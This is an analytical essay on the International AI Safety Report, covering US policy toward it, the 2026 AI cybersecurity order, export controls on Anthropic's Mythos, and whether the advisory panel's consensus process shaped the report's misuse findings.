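Vance was attacking caution about AI in general, so his speech is at most an indirect response to the report, as are the policies that followed. In mid-2025 the administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. In an AI plan published in July, the White House complained that too many international efforts had promoted such regulation. Two months later, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and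 technology adviser, told the UN that the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*.

The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 report but, as Bengio confirmed when it came out, declined to sign the final version. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, still listed panel members from 30 countries. The February 2026 list names 29 countries, and the United States is the only country on the 2025 panel missing from it.

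The Department of Commerce did not publicly explain the decision at the time, and the reason is still not known outside the administration. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, so the refusal may have been part of a wider retreat from international commitments. Officials may also have objected to something in the text. Their comments on the drafts, which are not public, might settle the question.

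Bengio said that the more agreement there was around the world, the better. But the report's content did not depend on American backing. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other American universities still helped to write it, and the largest American AI companies reviewed it. The loss was mainly political, because the government with the most influence over those companies no longer backed the findings.

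### What the administration did about hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones. After a year of arguing against restrictions, the administration began to intervene in the release of individual models. The dates below come from the Center for American Progress, Center for AI Safety reporting and Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. The article's full title describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system.

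| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. |
| 12 June | The Department of Commerce applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdraws them. |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. |
| 1 July | Anthropic's models return. |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad release of GPT-5.6. |
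| 4 August | Officials brief AI companies in private on a finished framework for testing models. |
| 13 October | The framework is still unpublished. |

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. It lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

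For defence, the order also sets up a clearinghouse in which the government and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, possibly including the most advanced models. The 2025 report and later researchers described these kinds of organisation as the most exposed. The Attorney General must also prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

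The order does not mention the report, and the Center for American Progress traces the order to Mythos, so these measures are weak evidence that the government acted on the report's advice. They also cover only one of the four misuse subjects, with no provisions on biological weapons, fake content or influence campaigns.

The export controls were much more forceful. On 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter worked as a ban because a company cannot easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a public chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this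 use of export law unprecedented because the government was controlling the use of a model and not just the transfer of technology.

It is hard to tell how far the controls reflected a judgement about misuse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the apparent trigger was a report from Amazon of a way around the model's safeguards. The decision did not follow a formal test or use an agreed threshold. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. A June analysis in Lawfare noted that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the move, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

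That last point weakens the defence of the controls as a response to risk, because a safety rule should treat two models that can do equal harm alike, whatever the government thinks of the companies that made them. The later limits on GPT-5.6 partly address this complaint, since they show that officials were worried about more than one company. The Center for American Progress, which strongly opposed how the administration had acted, also accepted that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate".

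The June order produced a framework that could have set consistent rules, but the White House kept it secret. Senate Democrats asked for a detailed public version, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials also planned to include open-weight models once these reached the frontier. At the time, the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tests, down from six to ten months in 2025.

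Conner lists basic questions that the secrecy leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The answer to the second question could affect the International AI Safety Report itself, because Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models and its results are some of the best independent evidence on hacking. If the framework restricted that access, the report would have to rely even more on what companies choose to publish. It could not use the National Security Agency's results instead, because those are classified.

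### Did Washington reject the findings or the forum?

The administration's later behaviour suggests that it did not reject the findings on cyberattacks. In a summary of the June order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), which belongs to the president's party, warned of models that can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and run complex operations with "minimal human input". This goes further than Bengio and colleagues, who wrote in February that AI could not yet reliably carry out long attacks alone.

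The Trump administration objected mostly to international bodies. Kratsios attacked global governance, not any estimate of risk, and in February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Yet the administration was willing to discuss AI in settings where it had more control. It led a statement on the opportunities of AI that 34 other countries signed in June, and in September Trump discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

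The timing weakens this argument, however. The United States refused to back the report in February, and Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Officials who took AI hacking very seriously in June may have thought the danger exaggerated when they read the drafts, before they had seen what Mythos could do.

Some of the report's subjects were also unwelcome to the White House, whose 2025 plan recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to AI risk. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had dropped their sections on bias and the environment, which should have made the report easier for the administration to accept. But they had enlarged the chapter on influence, a subject close to misinformation. If officials did object to one of the misuse chapters, it was more likely that one than the chapter on cyberattacks.

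On balance, an objection to the forum better explains the refusal, at least for cyberattacks. The public record offers much less evidence on the other three subjects. The administration also had not settled on a consistent view of the risk by the autumn. In September, after months of deciding which models companies could release and when, Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this position even with Xi's.

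## Did the need for agreement among nominated advisers shape the findings?

The process for producing the International AI Safety Report could distort its findings in two opposite directions. The writers might soften a warning until the nominees of about thirty governments can all accept it. Or the Chair might choose writers who already agree about the danger, in which case nobody would challenge an exaggeration.

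The published rules give the nominees no veto, and the misuse chapters show little sign that the nominees weakened any estimate of risk. There is somewhat better evidence that the writers shared an outlook, especially in how the 2026 report treats studies of biological weapons. If the nominees' presence had an effect, it was probably a narrower one, that the cyberattack chapters never name a government as an attacker.

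### Who drafts and who decides

The rules come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures published about three months before the interim report of almost the same name. They work as follows:

1. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, as do the European Union and the United Nations.
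2. The Chair appoints the writers and the senior advisers. The secretariat gives advice on the choice of writers.
3. The panel meets at least twice for each report, with the Chair presiding, and comments on drafts.
4. The secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the resulting edits.
5. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the members to agreement. If they fail, the Chair decides.
6. The members see a near-final version. Anyone who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

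The Chair also has the final say on the scope and exact wording, so a panel member can have an objection printed but cannot block a sentence.

At the front of the interim report, Bengio wrote that the experts writing it, whom he led as Chair, "collectively had full discretion over its content". At the back, he wrote that he and the secretariat had "worked to reach consensus" within the panel. The two statements are compatible, because he had to seek agreement but could publish without it. Still, a Chair who wants thirty governments to keep supporting the project has a reason to give way on wording.

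Official descriptions differ widely on how much responsibility the panel had. The UK government wrote that the panel had overseen the interim report. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report wrote in 2026 that the panel "backed" the report, while Bengio and colleagues wrote in the report itself that the panel had given only technical feedback. In their introduction, they include the panel in a "writing team" of more than 100, but on their page about the process they say that team has just over 30 members. The narrowest description, technical feedback, is closest to the panel's formal powers.

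The British government also overstated the writers' isolation. It claimed on its web page for the 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that industry and government had no influence over the content. Yet according to the same page, the writers considered feedback from companies and others and used it where needed. Some panel members were civil servants, and part of the secretariat that handled their comments worked for a British government institute. It would have been more accurate to claim that no company or government controlled the content.

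The interim report had a similar gap. Bengio had kept companies out of its review, but Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group to the panel. Sony does not make a leading chatbot, so any conflict of interest was probably minor. But his nomination shows that the Chair could not keep out someone with a commercial interest if a government nominated them.

It is less clear which rules applied to the 2026 report. The 2024 procedures covered only the interim and 2025 reports, and the government planned to review them before any later report. In July 2025, a British government notice still stated that the report could include dissenting views, and the notice's change log shows a new list of members but no new rules. In their own account of the 2026 process, Bengio and colleagues listed the panel as one of several groups of reviewers and did not mention consensus or recorded dissent.

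### A stricter model for governments

When the UK government announced the rules, it said they were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But the two procedures differ on the most important point. According to the UN Environment Programme, the IPCC's 195 member governments agree by consensus on the scope and outline of its reports, and later approve and adopt the results. Government delegates go through each summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists check that every change is consistent with the longer chapters.

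This gives a small minority a lot of power. Suppose each of 195 governments had a 1% chance of objecting to a particular sentence, independently of the others. The sentence would have about a 14% chance of drawing no objections. Many objections are easy to settle, but the delegates have to settle them before the summary can be published.

In return, a government that has approved every line of a summary cannot easily disown it. By contrast, the United States could decline to back the 2026 edition of the AI report without delaying it or changing its text, but the governments that did back it are not committed to any of its findings.

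*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommended letting an advisory council amend the wording of UN reports on AI. Each amendment would need a two-thirds majority, as would the final report if the council could not reach consensus. In a council of 30, for example, 20 members could impose a change and 11 could block one. The proposal was meant to win political support, and it would have given the council far more power over the text than Bengio's panel has.

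### The only recorded objections

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee. None of the panel's other 31 members at the time recorded a differing view.

In the first entry, Seoighe called the report's general tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report described the future of AI as undetermined. But he thought the language might give the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could reduce the report's influence on policymakers.

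In the second, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, from a social as well as a technical point of view. He also wanted them to cover the range of regulations that could reduce the risks to society, alongside technical solutions, and human rights assessments, which can reduce risks before anyone develops or deploys a system. He considered the omission of these assessments significant.

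Neither entry disputes a finding about misuse. Seoighe's complaint about tone is the closest any panel member came in public to calling the report alarmist, but he worried that gloomy language would make readers give up. He did not claim that the report overestimated the chance of a biological attack or a cyberattack. Adopting his second entry would have lengthened the list of harms.

Seoighe's complaint about tone may have had some effect. In the 2025 report, Bengio warned that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism", and he devoted a key finding to the idea that people's choices will determine its future. He also wrote that AI helps people and organisations be more effective most of the time, in most applications. These passages address the complaint quite precisely, but no published document links them to Seoighe, and the interim report had already stated that nothing about AI's future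 was inevitable.

His other requests had less success. The 2025 report still concentrated on technical ways of managing risk. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added sections on human autonomy and society's resilience, but they left human rights and other broader subjects to assessments such as the UN's.

### Does silence mean agreement?

The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 reports list no section for differing views. The rules also allow dissent in footnotes, but the footnotes in the 2025 chapters on cyberattacks and biological weapons only refer readers to Bengio's late note about OpenAI's o3. No footnote in the 2026 chapter on cyberattacks records dissent either.

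The panel members may not all have agreed. Seoighe was still Ireland's nominee in July 2025, according to the British government's list of members. By February 2026, his request about human rights was still largely unmet, and the subject was more clearly outside the report's scope than before. He may have changed his mind or decided that one protest was enough. Either way, a member's request can go unmet without any sign of it in the next edition. The only sign of the American refusal was the absence of the United States from a list of countries.

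Members also differ in how freely they can speak. The July 2025 list includes a computer science professor from Brazil, a Sony executive and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. A professor can publish a personal objection with little risk. Readers may take a government lawyer's objection as official policy, so the lawyer has more reason to send it privately. If the writers then change the disputed sentence, they have no disagreement left to record, and readers can't see the lawyer's influence.

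Bengio never claimed that the contributors were unanimous. In the interim and 2025 reports, the experts said they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major". The 2026 version is milder and says only that contributors "differ on some points". None of these statements identifies who disagreed or about what.

The nominees' silence shows that none of them thought a misuse finding was wrong enough to object to publicly in the report. This is some evidence against gross distortion, but little evidence against smaller changes, such as a more cautious adjective or an omitted example.

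### What each kind of distortion would look like

The report's text should differ from the evidence in recognisable ways if the need for agreement weakened its warnings, and in different ways if a shared outlook exaggerated them.

| Where to look | If agreement diluted the warnings | If a shared outlook inflated them |
|---|---|---|
| Claims compared with the evidence | Weaker than the cited studies support | Stronger than the cited studies support |
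| Changes between editions | Old hedges survive as the evidence grows | Claims grow faster than the evidence |
| Treatment of individual studies | Worrying results get more criticism | Reassuring results get more criticism |
| Summary compared with chapters | Summary more cautious, since advisers care most about it | Summary less cautious |
| Missing details | Those that would embarrass a government | Those that would reassure the reader |

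Both could happen at once and partly cancel out, so a moderate sentence is not proof of a neutral process.

The official summaries count against the idea that the need for agreement diluted the findings. Nominees who wanted a milder report would have had most reason to insist on qualifications in the summaries, yet the summaries dropped many of the qualifications in the 2026 chapters. A lack of space explains these omissions at least as well as a shared outlook does.

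The Chair's power to appoint the writers is the most obvious way a shared outlook could enter the report. Six of the 33 people on the 2026 writing team worked at Forethought, Apollo Research, SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which all study the risks of advanced AI. But the team also included prominent sceptics such as Sayash Kapoor. Only four of the interim report's 16 writers were on the 2026 team, so a shared outlook would have had to survive two rounds of new appointments, although the same Chair made them.

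Contributors' accounts do not suggest that the panel put pressure on them. Kapoor valued the range of opinions among contributors. Chinasa Okolo later criticised the priorities of the AI safety field but did not accuse the nominees of interfering. Bengio praised the contributors' collaborative spirit. People who helped to write a report have reason to speak well of it, so these accounts are weak evidence. But nobody has publicly described a nominee forcing a change to a misuse chapter.

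### A biological sentence

Each edition's chapter on biological weapons opens with a box of key information, and the lead claim about the danger in that box has changed twice. The interim report said that AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat". The 2025 report said that AI was lowering some barriers to weapons development "for both novices and experts". The 2026 report said that AI systems "can provide detailed information relevant to developing" such weapons.

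The first change was large, and the evidence supported only part of it. OpenAI had found that experts preferred o1's plans to plans by people with doctorates 72% of the time, which is relevant to what AI could offer an expert, but it had not tested whether o1 helped novices. Bengio cited other tests in which AI helped novices plan faster than they could with the internet alone, so the claim about novices had some basis. But in the same box he called the practical value of such plans to novices uncertain. The opening claim was therefore stronger than the evidence given for it, as the theory of a shared outlook predicts.

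The second change, by contrast, made the opening claim so mild that hardly anyone would dispute it, even though models had become much more capable by 2026. Bengio and colleagues kept the stronger claim just below the box, where they wrote that AI can lower barriers of expertise and allow "more actors to cause harm". Nominees who wanted to suppress that claim would have had little reason to leave it there, so the milder opening does not seem to be a sign of dilution. It was also closer to the evidence, since the laboratory trial released two weeks later found no clear benefit for novices.

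The executive summary's sentence about physical obstacles became more worrying over the same period. In 2025, Bengio wrote that real attempts to make such weapons "still require substantial additional resources and expertise". A year later, he and his colleagues wrote that it was difficult to assess how far material barriers still constrained people. This change also had some basis. The 2025 chapter describes a study in which some of the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned. But the same study found that updated software could catch around 97% of them, so the barrier could be repaired.

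The 2026 chapter's treatment of individual studies is the clearest sign of a shared outlook. Bengio and colleagues criticised the earlier uplift studies, which had found little or no benefit from AI, for their small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants. They made no such criticism of Anthropic's trial, which had found a substantial benefit, even though outside reviewers had found its results hard to interpret. In the interim report, Bengio had set a goal of being more explicit about how compelling each piece of research was, but the 2026 chapter did this mainly for the reassuring studies.

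Part of this has an innocent explanation, because the earlier studies tested weaker models and so deserved less weight. That does not explain why only one side's methods were criticised. But one passage is not enough evidence that the whole team leaned towards alarm, and the chapter also presents the sceptics' argument about equipment, materials and skill.

### A cyberattack sentence

The sentence on whether AI favours attackers or defenders is a better test of whether the findings were diluted, because it barely changed while the evidence that attackers were using AI became strong. All three editions leave the question open, and the wording changed only from "remains unclear" in 2025 to "remains uncertain" in 2026.

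The hedge stayed in place despite a lot of new evidence, so it looks like one that a committee found convenient. The 2026 chapter is also less specific than the 2025 one. In 2025, Bengio named two conditions under which attackers would gain the advantage and explained why hospitals and small firms were especially exposed. A year later, he and his colleagues wrote that the balance depended partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards. They mentioned that critical sectors were slow to adopt AI tools, but left out the two conditions and the hospitals.

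Pressure from the panel is still an unlikely explanation, because it is hard to see which government would object to a warning about hospitals. The 2026 edition had new lead writers, who had much more to report about real attacks in the same number of pages. The question is also difficult, since better evidence that attackers use AI does not show how much defenders gain from it.

Governments would have a much stronger motive to object to being named as attackers, and the chapters consistently leave out their names. In the 2025 chapter, Bengio described state-sponsored groups that used AI to translate technical papers and study satellite communications, but he did not name the states. He also described Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, without mentioning that experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, which both had nominees on the panel.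 In 2026, Bengio and colleagues used Anthropic's account of an AI-assisted spying campaign but left out the company's claim that China, which also had a nominee, was behind it.

This is the best evidence that the panel's membership affected the text, although it is circumstantial. It is often hard to prove who carried out a cyberattack, and a scientific review of AI can reasonably leave that to intelligence agencies. The writers may have decided for themselves not to name countries, but avoiding offence to thirty governments would be an obvious reason to do so.

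The omission makes the chapter less useful to anyone deciding which attackers to prepare for, though it does not make the danger look smaller, since the 2026 report says plainly that state-sponsored attackers use AI.

### A UN panel with the same co-chair

The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI, which recruits its experts differently. According to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, the General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 and voted in February 2026 to appoint its members for three years. The United Nations says that the Secretary-General recommended all 40 candidates and that the panel is meant to reflect differences in gender, geography and technological development.

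The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-chair with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel's members include people from universities, companies, civil society and governments. It produces annual reports and shorter briefs on particular subjects. It published its preliminary report in mid-2026 and a brief on AI agents in September. Critics called the brief opaque and too favourable to companies.

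The complaint about opacity applies to only part of the International AI Safety Report. The report names all its writers, advisers and reviewers, and marks sources from AI companies with asterisks. Its basic rules are also public, but its decisions are much harder to follow. Roel Dobbe complained that the 2025 report did not explain how the contributors chose the risks, and outsiders cannot see what the nominees asked for or how the writers replied. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' responses. If Bengio's team did the same, anyone could check whether a nominee had asked to remove a country's name, or whether a reviewer had questioned the treatment of Anthropic's trial.

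The charge that the report is too kind to companies is also partly fair. The 2026 chapter on cyberattacks omits outside researchers' doubts about Anthropic's account of the spying campaign, and the chapter on fake content has little about companies' duties. Eighteen companies also reviewed the draft. However, none of the 2026 writers is listed as working for an AI developer, while the UN panel includes members from the private sector. Bengio and colleagues also wrote in their executive summary that developers have incentives to withhold important information.

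The UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the world than the report does. Its members come from all five UN regions, while almost all the institutions listed for the 2026 report's writers are in North America or Europe. The report's nominated advisers include people from other countries, but they only comment on it.

Some critics thought the UN panel redundant, but comparing two reviews could be a useful check on both, particularly if one had picked writers with a shared outlook. However, Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so a finding that appears in both has less independent support than it seems to.
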